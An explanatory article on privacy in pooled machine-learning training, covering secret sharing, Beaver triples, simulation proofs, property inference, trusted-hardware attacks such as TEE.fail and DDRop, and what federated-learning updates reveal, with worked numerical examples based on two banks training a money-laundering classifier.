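# Privacy in secure multi-party machine learning: what pooled training protects and what it leaks

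## Why do organisations train on pooled data, and what does each want to hide?

Secure multi-party training, or pooled training for short, is a family of methods that let several organisations train one machine-learning model on their combined data without showing that data to one another. It draws on long-standing cryptographic research into computing with secret inputs. Banks, hospitals, drug companies and other organisations are interested in it when each holds part of a useful dataset. The literature calls each participant a party.

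Two banks might both want a program to detect money laundering, in which criminal proceeds pass through ordinary-looking accounts until the money seems lawful. Each bank has its own transaction records and a fairly short list of confirmed cases, and a program trained on one bank's records can learn only the patterns that occurred there. According to Google Cloud, which develops fraud detection systems with the banking industry, fraud detection in general has this weakness, because a single institution's data is limited and schemes that run through several banks and countries are hard to see in it. With both banks' records, the program would have more cases, and more kinds of case, to learn from. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, used money laundering as a test case for secure data sharing at an event in 2019. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party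 Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) uses the same example to study what such an arrangement leaks.

Neither bank can simply hand over its files, because transactions are personal data, banks owe their customers confidentiality, and A and B compete for the same customers. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which brings together authorities, banks and technology firms, concluded in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that institutions often withhold intelligence they could legally share. This legal leeway helps with a tip about one suspicious account, but probably much less with exchanging two complete customer databases, and it does not remove the rivalry between the banks.

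In medicine, the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make it hard to collect them in one place (Boutros 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*).

### What the parties train, and what they get back

The banks' program is a classifier, which takes a description of a case and assigns it to one of a few classes, here "suspicious" and "ordinary". The banks train it on a table in which each row is a record, such as one customer, and each column is a feature, such as age, occupation or the number of transfers abroad last month. One further column, the target, holds the class that investigators have already established for each record.

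The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and can have from a few dozen to many millions of them. The training procedure feeds in records whose answers are known, compares the formula's output with each answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole table. Training produces the final set of parameters. Given a new customer, the trained classifier returns a probability for each class, for instance 0.93 for suspicious and 0.07 for ordinary.

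Each row in the table slightly changes the model's parameters during training. Similar rows change them in similar directions, so a trait that many of one bank's customers share can leave a trace in the parameters, even though they are not a copy of the table.

In the pooled version, the procedure runs over A's rows and B's rows stacked together. The classifier learns patterns that appear at either bank, but it does not connect the two halves of a launderer's trail that is split between them. To do that, the banks would have to match accounts with each other, which is a different computation.

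When training ends, each bank gets either white-box or black-box access to the classifier. With white-box access, it receives the parameters and can run the classifier on its own machines. With black-box access, the parameters stay hidden, for example encrypted on a server, and the bank can only send in a customer's details and read the answer. White-box access allows everything that black-box access does and also reveals the parameters, so black-box access is the more cautious choice. It still has to allow some queries, or the bank would gain nothing from the training.

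### Joint projects of 2025 and 2026

Several groups of organisations now train models together in practice, mostly by federated learning, in which each party computes model updates on its own data and sends only the updates. Federated learning protects data differently from fully cryptographic training, but the organisations' motives are the same.

Four American cancer centres run the Cancer AI Alliance. Dana-Farber, one of the four, said at the launch that their combined data covered over a million patients, and gave rare cancers and more varied patient groups as main reasons to pool it. Eight pilot projects are under way. Fred Hutch (2026), another of the centres, describes one on cancers that have spread to the bones. Up to half of patients with metastatic cancer develop these growths, too many to irradiate them all, so the researchers want a model that identifies the patients who would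 gain most from early radiation. Fred Hutch first chooses a model structure using its own patients' data, then sends the model to the other centres. Each removes identifying details from its records, trains the model on roughly 70% of them and returns the weights. A central server merges the weights and sends the updated model back for another round. The remaining 30% of the records are held back for testing. In March 2026 the project had no results yet, but its lead hoped to have a working model within a few months.

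Banks have reached the trial stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, worked with 13 financial institutions on detecting payment fraud, a problem closely related to money laundering. A model they trained jointly on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. This is weak evidence of real gains, because artificial transactions contain only the patterns that somebody put there. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

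The drug industry has firmer numbers on the benefit of pooling. Five pharmaceutical companies jointly refined OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them, on more than 20,000 structures from their own research. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the refined model beat the best public model tested by 10 or 11 points on two accuracy measures, and also beat every model refined on one partner's data alone. Apheris supplies the technology and so has an interest in the result, but the test used 1,056 private structures that the companies had kept out of training, which is the data they care about. The companies own the model's weights, so each has white-box access to a model that its competitors' data helped to shape. This is normal in federated learning, where every participant receives a copy of the trained model, as ORNL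 (the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States) points out.

### One customer, or the whole customer base

Bank B has two quite different things to hide from bank A.

A bank wants to hide facts about individual customers, such as whether a particular person banks there, what she earns, and whether investigators have flagged her account. Protecting these facts is called record-level privacy, which is what "privacy" means to most people and in most privacy rules.

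It may also want to hide facts about its customers taken together. Suppose B has 50,000 customers and 30,000 of them earn above some threshold. The 60% share is aggregate information, a fact about the dataset as a whole (also called a dataset property or population-level information). Income is the sensitive attribute, the feature whose distribution B wants to hide. The share identifies nobody, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a bank that knows how many of its rival's customers have high incomes, or how many are women, can design a marketing campaign to win them over.

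If one high earner leaves bank B, the dataset loses everything it held about that person, but the share of high earners falls only from 60% to 59.9992%. A method that hides whether any one customer is in the data can therefore still reveal the share almost exactly. A leaked record harms the person it describes, whereas a leaked share primarily exposes the organisation that owns the data.

In health care, the record-level secret might be that a certain woman's file is in a hospital's cancer dataset. The aggregate secret might be the proportion of female patients, an example that Zhang and colleagues use, or something more awkward for the hospital, such as the proportion of patients who had to return to surgery. With sales data, nearly all of the secret is aggregate. If two retailers train a model together to forecast demand, one row may record the sale of one kettle, and hardly anyone would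 mind its disclosure. But the distribution of sales across a retailer's products would show a competitor which lines the business depends on.

Some aggregate facts are public, such as the statistics that hospitals publish about their patients and banks publish about their customers. Zhang and colleagues count a dataset's global properties as confidential when they relate to proprietary information that the owner does not want to share, so what counts as confidential depends on the owner and the market.

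### While the computation runs, and after it ends

Data in a joint project is exposed both during and after training. During training, records or values computed from them pass through machines and networks that the owner does not fully control. Protection at this stage is called input privacy. After training, the parties hold a result that depends on the data, and limiting what that result reveals is called output privacy.

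Input privacy does not guarantee output privacy, because a computation can hide every record completely while it runs and still produce a result that lets one party infer facts about another's data.

A pooled result can reveal one party's secret even when the computation is secure. Suppose bank A has 100,000 customers, 30,000 of them above an income threshold, and bank B has 50,000 customers. The banks use secure multi-party computation (MPC), cryptographic methods that let parties compute a result on their combined inputs and learn nothing beyond that result. They compute the share of high earners among all their customers, which is 40%. Bank A takes 40% of 150,000, which is 60,000, subtracts its own 30,000, and finds that 30,000 of B's customers are high earners. To do this, A needs to know only how many customers B has, a figure that banks often publish. A classifier is a far more complicated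 output than a percentage, and extracting a share from it takes more work, but the same reasoning applies.

Public descriptions of joint training dwell mostly on inputs. Fred Hutch stresses that patient data stays behind each centre's firewall. The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (EDPS, 2025) credits federated learning with reducing privacy risks because raw data stays where it is. Both statements are fair, but they concern only the period before the model is finished. Apheris does address the output, reporting that it attacks the trained models and that these tests confirm they leak no sensitive information. How far this should reassure a drug company depends on which secret the attacks targeted. If an attack failed to rebuild any protein structure from the weights, that would not settle whether a competitor could infer which diseases the company is working on.

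### A partner that follows the rules

In the two-bank case, the threat comes from bank A, which has a contract with B and a legitimate copy of the result. A participant like this is usually called honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol and uses its true data but tries to learn more from what it receives.

Zhang and colleagues give practical reasons for assuming this much honesty. A wants a good classifier, and feeding false records into the training might make it perform badly. Doing so could also end the partnership if B noticed. A cannot easily tamper with the training program either, since both banks may want to read the code before it runs on their data. Reading the code also guards against a program that secretly writes customer records into the weights.

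Bank A runs none of these risks if it only tries to learn about Bank B's data. It probes the classifier after training has finished, with queries that look like ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues needed fewer than a thousand queries to infer the make-up of another party's data, a number that would go unnoticed in a large bank's routine screening. A may want to know something coarse, such as whether most of B's customers are women, or something finer, such as whether the share is 70% or 90%.

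The assumption does leave out a partner that is willing to cheat, and some of the attacks that researchers have studied need one. The main ones are these:

- Membership inference finds out whether a given record was in the training data. A *Nature* study found that people whose data trains medical AI models may be open to it, and that under-represented groups may face a higher risk, according to Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026).
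- Extraction recovers pieces of the training data themselves, such as passages of text, from a model.
- Property inference, also called distribution inference, finds out aggregate information about the training data, such as bank B's share of high earners, from the trained model.
- Poisoning is the contribution of deliberately altered training records, and a party that does it is no longer honest-but-curious.

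## What does secure multi-party training guarantee, and how?

A secure training protocol lets each party learn the finished model, or only the model's answers if access is black-box, and nothing else about the other parties' records. To make this guarantee provable, cryptographers define "nothing else" by comparing the protocol with an imagined arrangement that cannot leak anything extra.

### An imagined trusted party

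Suppose banks A and B both trusted one person to keep every secret and never make a mistake. Each bank would send her its table of customers. She would stack the rows, run the agreed training program, give the classifier to both banks and destroy everything else. Cryptographers call this arrangement the ideal functionality. Since no such person exists, the banks exchange messages with each other instead. Their protocol is secure if taking part in it gives a bank no more than it could have got from the trusted person.

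To find out what bank A can learn from a secure protocol, one can therefore ignore the cryptography and ask what A could learn if the trusted person handed it the classifier. A could still study the classifier for as long as it liked and compare the classifier's answers with its own records, and the definition permits every conclusion A reaches this way. Zhang and colleagues' attack needs only the finished classifier, so they did not have to choose a protocol, and the attack works the same way whichever protocol produced the classifier.

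### Proof by simulation

A definition of security has to distinguish between what an attacker learns from a protocol's messages and what it already knew or could work out without them. Calling a protocol secure if bank A "learns nothing" about bank B's data does not make this distinction. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, explains why such a definition fails even for ordinary encryption. An eavesdropper may know beforehand that a message is in English, and will still know it after seeing the encrypted text, although the encryption leaked nothing.

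The proof does this with an algorithm called a simulator. A holds data x, B holds data y, and the agreed result is f(x, y). A's view of the protocol consists of x, the random numbers A drew and every message A received. The simulator receives only x and f(x, y) and must produce a complete fake view. If no program running in a reasonable time can tell the fake views from real ones, except with negligible probability, the protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious bank A. A second simulator must do the same for B. The reasoning is that if A could have generated the messages itself from its own data and the result, it cannot have learned anything more from the real ones.

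Training usually involves chance, since the program may start from random parameters and take the records in random order. The definition of security therefore needs a refinement. Lindell gives the example of two parties who should each receive an independent random sample of the pooled records. A faulty protocol might give both the same sample. Each party's view would look normal on its own, but each would know what the other had received. The general definition exposes this fault by comparing each view together with both parties' outputs.

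### Splitting a number into shares

Additive secret sharing is one of the simplest ways to build such a protocol. A party splits a secret number into random pieces, called shares, that add up to it, and gives the shares to different parties. The arithmetic is done modulo a fixed number, here 101, so adding 1 to 100 gives 0. Real systems use a far larger modulus, often 2^64, which suits ordinary 64-bit processors.

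Suppose bank A holds the number 30, bank B holds 45, and they want the sum. Bank A draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 72. It keeps 72 as one share of its 30 and sends B the other share, 59, because 72 + 59 = 131, and 131 − 101 = 30. Bank B splits its 45 into 12, which it sends to A, and 33, which it keeps. Each bank then adds the two shares it holds.

| | Bank A's share | Bank B's share | Total modulo 101 |
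|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 72 | 59 | 30 |
| B's number | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Sum | 84 | 92 | 75 |

Finally the banks tell each other 84 and 92. These add up to 176, which is 75 after subtracting 101.

B has seen the share 59, which fits every number that A might hold. If A's number were 0, A's own share would be 42, and if it were 100, A's share would be 41. A drew its share at random, so all 101 possibilities are equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help B narrow them down.

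The simulation proof can also be worked by hand here. Bank A received two messages, 12 and later 92. A simulator that knows only A's input, 30, and the result, 75, can invent both. It draws A's share, say 72 again, and a random first message from B, say 50. A's two shares would then add up to 122, which is 21 modulo 101, so B's second message has to be 54, because 21 + 54 = 75. The pair 50 and 54 never occurred, but it was exactly as likely as 12 and 92. Anyone who knows 30 and 75 can generate such pairs, so A learned nothing from the real pair beyond those two numbers.

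As with the pooled share of high earners, though, the result reveals B's number, because bank A can subtract its own 30 from 75 to get 45. The protocol worked correctly, since the trusted person would also have announced 75. A third bank would help a little. If bank C put in 20, the total would be 95, and A would learn only that B and C hold 65 between them. But A and B together could subtract their 75 and find C's 20.

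### Multiplying shared numbers

The banks can add shared numbers without sending any messages until they need the result. Multiplication is harder because it also requires multiplying numbers held by different banks. If A holds the shares 72 and 12, and B holds 59 and 33, the product of the two secrets is (72 + 59) × (12 + 33), which includes the terms 72 × 33 and 59 × 12.

A method from 1991, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, solves this with random numbers prepared in advance. A Beaver triple consists of two random numbers u and v and their product z = uv. The parties hold shares of all three, and nobody knows the numbers themselves. To multiply two secrets x and y, the parties compute and reveal the differences e = x − u and f = y − v. Since u and v are random and unknown, e and f look random too and give nothing away. The product then follows from an identity:

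xy = ef + e·v + f·u + z

Now e and f are public, and the parties hold shares of u, v and z. Each party multiplies its share of v by e and its share of u by f, then adds both products to its share of z. One party also adds ef, so the parties' results are shares of xy.

Take x = 6, y = 9 and the triple 4, 5, 20, working modulo 101. The parties reveal e = 6 − 4 = 2 and f = 9 − 5 = 4. Suppose A's shares of the triple are 50, 90 and 13, and B's are 55, 16 and 7. A computes 2 × 90 + 4 × 50 + 13 and adds ef = 8, which makes 401, or 98 modulo 101. B computes 2 × 16 + 4 × 55 + 7 = 259, or 57 modulo 101. The two results add up to 155, or 54 modulo 101, which is 6 × 9.

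A triple cannot safely mask two different secrets, because if the parties reveal both x − u and x′ − u, anyone can subtract one from the other and learn how far apart the secrets are. Training involves an enormous number of multiplications, so it uses many triples. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017), which described an early system that trained models this way on datasets of realistic size, split the work into two phases. In the offline phase, the parties make the triples, which do not depend on the data and so can be made before anyone has collected it. In the online phase, they train the model. For a small neural network on 60,000 records, the online phase took 653 seconds out of a total of about 21,000. Research has advanced considerably since then, but *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a system for running language models on secret inputs, still describes prepared triples as a common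 starting point.

### One training step

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that would suit the two banks. It gives each feature a weight, multiplies each feature of a customer by its weight and adds up the products to get a score u. The logistic function, f(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), with e here the mathematical constant 2.718…, turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training step then corrects every weight by a fixed rule, in which the known answer y is 1 for "suspicious" and 0 for "ordinary":

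new weight = old weight − α × (f(u) − y) × feature

The learning rate α is a small number that controls the size of the correction. Suppose a customer has feature values 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The score is 0.7 and the probability is 0.668. If investigators had flagged this customer, the error is −0.332 and the weights move to 0.566 and −0.267, so the classifier would now give the customer a slightly higher probability of being suspicious.

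In secure training the features, the answers and the weights all exist only as shares. The step runs as follows:

1. The parties multiply each feature by its weight, using triples, and add the products locally. They now hold shares of the score.
2. They compute shares of the logistic function of the score.
3. Each party subtracts its share of the answer. This needs no messages.
4. They multiply the error by each feature, again using triples.
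5. Each party scales its shares by the learning rate, which is public, and subtracts the results from its shares of the weights.

The parties repeat this with new customers, normally in batches of about a hundred, and keep the weights in shares until training ends. They can then combine the shares, which gives everyone white-box access, or keep them separate and compute each answer securely, which gives black-box access.

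Weights and features have decimals, but shares are whole numbers, so Mohassel and Zhang multiply every value by a power of two and keep it as an integer. Each multiplication during training produces extra digits, which each party cuts off its own share. The reconstructed value is almost always within one unit in the last place. They estimate that the probability of any larger error in a typical training run is about 1 in 4,000. Their models were as accurate as those from ordinary training.

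The parties also send much less data by multiplying whole tables at once. Each record is used several times during training but needs masking only once, so the parties exchange the masked table at the start and afterwards send only masked weights and errors. For linear regression, which is the same procedure without step 2, each server computes only about twice as much as in ordinary training.

Both parties know the training program, the number of features and the number of steps. To prepare the triples, they also need the number of records or an upper limit on it, so Bank A may learn the size of B's dataset even if B does not publish it.

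### Why the curve costs more than the multiplications

Step 2 is the difficult one because the exact logistic function can't be computed with sums and products alone. It also needs an exponential and a division, which the parties have to compute without seeing the score.

One option is to replace the logistic curve with a polynomial, which consists only of sums and products. Mohassel and Zhang tried this on images of handwritten digits. The classifier was right 98.64% of the time with the true logistic function, but only 84.64% with a polynomial of degree 5. A polynomial follows the curve near the middle but diverges further out, where the true curve flattens out at 0 or 1. Degree 10 brought the accuracy back to 98.54% but required many more multiplications. They instead chose a function made of three straight pieces: 0 for a score u below −½, u + ½ between −½ and ½, and 1 above ½. This reached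 98.62%.

To use the three pieces, the parties must determine which side of a threshold the secret score is on, which the shares hide. If the numbers from 51 to 100 represent negative values, 95 means −6. Bank A's share could then be 40 whether the secret is 6 or −6, with bank B holding 67 in the first case and 55 in the second. Neither bank can tell the sign from its own share. The sign depends on both shares, and to compute it in secret the banks have to add them digit by digit, carrying as they go.

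One way to do the comparison is with a garbled circuit, in which the parties write it as a network of logic gates. One party replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire with random strings and encrypts each gate's table, so that whoever holds one string for each input can unlock exactly one output string. The other party works through the network without knowing what any string means. It gets the strings for its own input by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one of two items and the sender does not learn which. Mohassel and Zhang use secret sharing for the sums and products and switch to a garbled circuit only for the comparison. Even so, on the same 60,000 records, the online phase took 8.9 seconds for logistic regression and 1.4 seconds for linear regression.

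Newer protocols have reduced the communication needed for comparisons, but comparisons still need more than multiplications. *Panther* (2025), a system for training models on networks of linked records, gives formulas for the communication each operation needs. With 64-bit numbers, a multiplication takes one round of messages and 256 bits. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and appears throughout neural networks, takes three rounds and 836 bits. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is computed by repeated approximation, and eight repetitions take 24 rounds and more than 6,000 bits for each score.

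Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages because it lets one machine do the work alone, adding and multiplying encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Ma (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, explains that every encrypted number contains a small random error for security. The error grows with each operation, particularly multiplication, and decryption fails when it grows too large. The computer can refresh the number with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, or the designers can limit in advance how many multiplications may follow one another, but training needs a great many in a row.

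### What the parties have to assume

Every proof of this kind rests on assumptions about how the parties behave. Most systems for secure training assume honest-but-curious parties, which Lindell calls a very weak model of an attacker. In the tutorial's oblivious transfer protocol, for example, the receiver is supposed to create two numbers, one with a secret key that unlocks the item it wants and one without any key. If it makes a key for both, it gets both items, and the sender can't tell. A protocol that is secure against malicious parties has to hold even if a party sends whatever it likes, so each party usually has to prove at every step, without revealing its data, that it followed the rules. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which presents a system for adapting language models to private data, assumes honest-but-curious parties for the sake of speed but acknowledges that the malicious model is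 closer to reality.

For the two banks, the honest-but-curious assumption covers an employee who saves every message and analyses it later, but not a hacker who takes over one bank's server and changes the program.

The next assumption is that the servers do not collude. In Mohassel and Zhang's protocol, any number of data owners send shares to two servers, run by different organisations, which then do the training. Their proof holds if an attacker controls one server and any number of data owners. If the two servers combine their shares, they can read everyone's data, so the protection depends on choosing operators who will not collude. Triples are slow to produce, and the data owners could generate them much faster than the servers. This shortcut requires a stricter assumption, because a data owner who colludes with one server can then reconstruct the weights in the middle of training,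 and these indirectly reveal something about the other owners' records.

All parties can also share the work, so that one honest party is enough to protect its own input. This takes more computation and communication, and it weakens the guarantee that everyone gets the result. Some protocols can guarantee this when fewer than half the parties are dishonest, but no protocol can do so in general with only two parties or a dishonest majority. In the addition example, bank A could wait for B's 92, work out the 75, and never send its own 84. The usual guarantee is then "security with abort", which means that B's data stays as protected as before, but B may not get the sum, or the classifier, that A now has. Contracts can deal with some of this, since B will notice.

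No protocol checks whether the inputs are true. Bank A could enter 0 instead of 30, and both banks would receive 45 as the sum. The trusted person would also have computed 45 from that input, so the definition does not count this as a breach, even when parties are malicious. What a party can gain by lying about its data is a separate problem.

### What secure training costs in 2025 and 2026

Secure training is now practical for small models. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a small medical neural network that three dedicated servers trained on shares of patient data. Twenty passes over the data took about 20 minutes on a 5-gigabit-per-second connection and about 45 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, so communication accounts for much of the training time. The hospitals only have to deliver their shares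 and can go offline during training. In a related test, the model estimated the proportion of leukaemia cells in a sample with an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training.

Two systems give similar results for other models. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) reports that 12 participants trained a small probabilistic model, with 408 parameters, in less than half an hour. *VIRGOS* (2025) trains neural networks on linked records, such as papers that cite each other, and one pass over each of three standard datasets needed 0.3 to 1.3 gigabytes of traffic. A money-laundering classifier with a few dozen features should also need relatively little computation and traffic, although two banks with millions of customers would have far more rows than these tests used.

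Most of these timings come from servers on a fast local network, where a message and its answer take under a millisecond. Network delay matters more over long distances. If each round of messages takes 80 milliseconds, a computation with 1,000 successive rounds has to wait 80 seconds for them. Mohassel and Zhang argue that the fast case is not unrealistic for finance, because banks and payment networks often have dedicated lines between them.

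Language models take much more time and communication to train under MPC. SecP-Tuning measured ordinary fine-tuning (continuing a finished model's training on new data) under MPC, using RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. With texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single training step took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic. Nearly three quarters of the time went into the second half of the step, which computes how to correct each parameter. Softmax also required a lot of work. A language model uses it to compare every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that work.

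A complete run on short film-review sentences took 66 hours and 67 terabytes. SecP-Tuning cut this to 9 hours and 14 terabytes. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only a short string of numbers placed before the text. It also drops the resource-intensive second half of each training step. Instead, the data owner tries variations of the string and keeps those that do better. Accuracy was about the same on film reviews (89.0% against 87.8%) but clearly lower on sorting news articles (82.1% against 88.4%). The method also depends on a single data owner who can see the results in the clear after every step. Two rival banks would first have to agree on who may see them.

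In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues at Zama, a company that develops homomorphic encryption, also used it to fine-tune a Llama model with about a billion parameters, so that remote computers handled only encrypted data. Their method trains small add-on tables of numbers and leaves the original weights, which are public, unchanged. It again serves a single data owner who rents computing power, so it does not pool records.

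Where the two have been compared directly, MPC tends to be faster than homomorphic encryption. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) used a ready-made network of the type used in language models to turn inputs into features, and trained only a small network on top, once with each method. Both came close to the accuracy of ordinary training, but MPC was far faster.

The largest savings come from protecting less of the data. *Hadal* (Choncholas, Peceny and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where one party holds all the features, another holds the answers, and only the answers need protection from the party that receives the model. Using homomorphic encryption, it takes 33 seconds and 8 gigabytes of traffic per batch, compared with 54 minutes and a terabyte for earlier work that protects both features and answers. It trains BERT-tiny, a very small language model, in 20 milliseconds per example,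 or about five and a half hours for one pass over a million examples. Ma and colleagues made their MPC training about three times faster by decrypting the true and predicted answers during training. In the banks' case, those answers are the marks "suspicious" and "ordinary". Even without names attached, they would show how many suspicious customers each batch contained, and if a batch came from bank B alone, bank A would learn an aggregate fact about B's customers directly from the training.

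## What changes when parties use trusted hardware or exchange model updates?

Parties that find MPC too slow or too expensive usually either send encrypted records to a processor built to hide its work from whoever runs the machine, or keep the records at home and exchange model updates. Both designs avoid most of the overhead by computing on ordinary numbers instead of shares. Both also expose information that the ideal functionality, the imagined trusted person who hands over only the finished classifier, would keep secret.

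### Hardware in place of the trusted person

A trusted execution environment is a processor area that shields data and code from the machine's operator. On today's servers it usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares one physical server with others. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. It also blocks the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines on a server, from reading or altering the protected memory.

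The two banks still need to know which software is running on a machine they cannot see. Remote attestation lets them check:

1. The banks agree on a training program and compute its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The operator starts the program in a protected virtual machine. The processor computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report that contains it, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
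3. Each bank checks the signature and compares the fingerprints. If they match, it sends its records over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
4. The program trains on the unencrypted records and sends both banks the classifier.

With trusted hardware, the banks depend on the processor's manufacturer, which MPC does not require. They also depend on the operator learning nothing useful by watching the machine from outside.

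### What memory accesses reveal

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts of it a program uses. Suppose the training program keeps a counter for each of ten income bands and adds 1 to the matching counter for each customer. An operator who can see which counter the program updates learns every customer's band, and therefore bank B's income distribution, without decrypting anything.

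An oblivious algorithm prevents this by accessing memory in the same order whatever the data. Here, the program would touch all ten counters for every customer, adding 1 to the right one and 0 to the other nine, which takes ten times as many additions. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues developed oblivious versions of five standard methods, including decision trees and neural networks, and ran them on Intel's SGX processors. The overhead was several orders of magnitude lower than that of the MPC systems of the time. Oblivious training does nothing to prevent leaks from the finished model, which Zhang and colleagues studied.

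Ten years later, a malicious cloud operator can still observe memory accesses. *TDXRay* (2026) presents tools that trace the accesses of a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, down to a single cache line, typically 64 bytes. Intel replied in a notice, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can prevent the leak in software by following its guidance. AMD, in a notice with the same title, classed the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP promises to stop, and recommended code whose running time does not depend on secrets. *SNPeek* (2025) introduces a toolkit for measuring such leaks on AMD's processors and describes the existing remedies as either too specialised or too slow for practical use. So a bank that checks the training program before attestation has to check its memory accesses as well as its results.

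### Attacks on server processors in 2025 and 2026

The physical attacks of these two years use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and used it to watch the memory traffic of current Intel and AMD servers.

The attack by Chuang and colleagues relies on deterministic encryption. On these processors, the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can notice when a value recurs. To sign an attestation report, the processor repeatedly looks up table entries determined by the digits of the secret key. The team recorded the ciphertext of every entry, recognised the entries as the processor read them, and worked out the key from a single signature. With an Intel attestation key, an attacker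 can sign a report for any software on any machine. The team also ran graphics-card workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check, so the weakness also affects the hardware on which organisations would train large models.

In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.

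An attacker can also tamper with the memory instead of watching it. Battering RAM, disclosed in September 2025, made two addresses point to the same place in memory, but it worked only on older DDR4 memory. A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended active attacks to the newer DDR5. It uses a $159 device that makes the memory module silently discard selected writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the team used this to give a rogue virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one. Bank B could then check the report, find nothing wrong and send its customer records to a program that copies them.

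All these attacks require somebody to open the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres are therefore harder targets. KU Leuven (2025), the university where Battering RAM was developed, lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access. The machine's location matters a great deal to the two banks. If it is in bank A's own server room, A has all the time it needs to attack it. If a neutral cloud company hosts it, A would have to bribe or deceive somebody, and both banks could insist on evidence of the machine's location, a check that some users of trusted hardware have started to introduce.

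Other attacks require no circuit board. When a server with SEV-SNP starts up, a security processor on the chip fills in a table recording who owns each part of memory. *Mior* (2026) describes how an operator can divert those writes to a device under its control, so that part of the table stays empty and the hypervisor can set its own rules. The ETH Zurich researchers could then read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attack requires control of the server's start-up software, but AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that this software may be hostile. Skyfall, published the same week in November, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine by reading data left in the processor's cache. AMD treats both as flaws to repair and has released updates for the processors,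 with further ones for server makers scheduled for November and December.

A weakness of attestation is that a valid report shows which software is running but not where. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

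The makers of trusted hardware fix software vulnerabilities, leave developers to defend against side channels, and exclude physical attacks from their protections. The hardware therefore protects the banks well against a curious cloud employee who has only software access, but much less against a determined operator who can tamper with the machine.

### One round of federated learning

Each round follows the pattern of the Fred Hutch project. A central server sends out the current model, and each party trains it on its own records, using either one small batch or several passes over all of them. Each party then returns an update, either its new weights or the changes to them. The server averages the updates, usually giving more influence to parties with more records, and starts the next round with the result.

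Suppose a weight starts the round at 0.50. Bank A, with 100,000 customers, returns 0.56, and bank B, with 50,000, returns 0.44. A's value counts twice as much as B's, so the new weight is (2 × 0.56 + 0.44) / 3 = 0.52. When A receives 0.52, it can compute B's value as 3 × 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.44. With only two parties, each can work out the other's update in every round, even if the server is trustworthy. In secure training under MPC, the weights stay in shares throughout training, and A sees only their final values.

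### What an update reveals

An update computed from one customer can reveal that customer's features and label. The training step for logistic regression changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the feature. Most such classifiers also include a constant feature, which is 1 for everybody. The customer from the earlier example had feature values 2 and 1 and an error of −0.332. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights change by 0.0664 and 0.0332, and the constant's weight by 0.0332. Anyone who sees these changes can divide the first two by the third to recover the features, 2 and 1. They can also tell that the customer was marked suspicious, because the constant's weight rose, which happens only with that label.

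Because a model update averages over a batch of customers, it can reveal what share of them have a given trait. Suppose Bank B trains on 100 ordinary customers, 60 of them women, with a feature that is 1 for women and 0 for men. If all weights start at zero, the classifier gives everyone a probability of 0.5, so every error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for women changes by −0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.03 and the constant's weight by −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. Dividing the first change by the second gives 60%, the share of women. If two of the men had been marked suspicious, the result would be 62.5%, which is still close.

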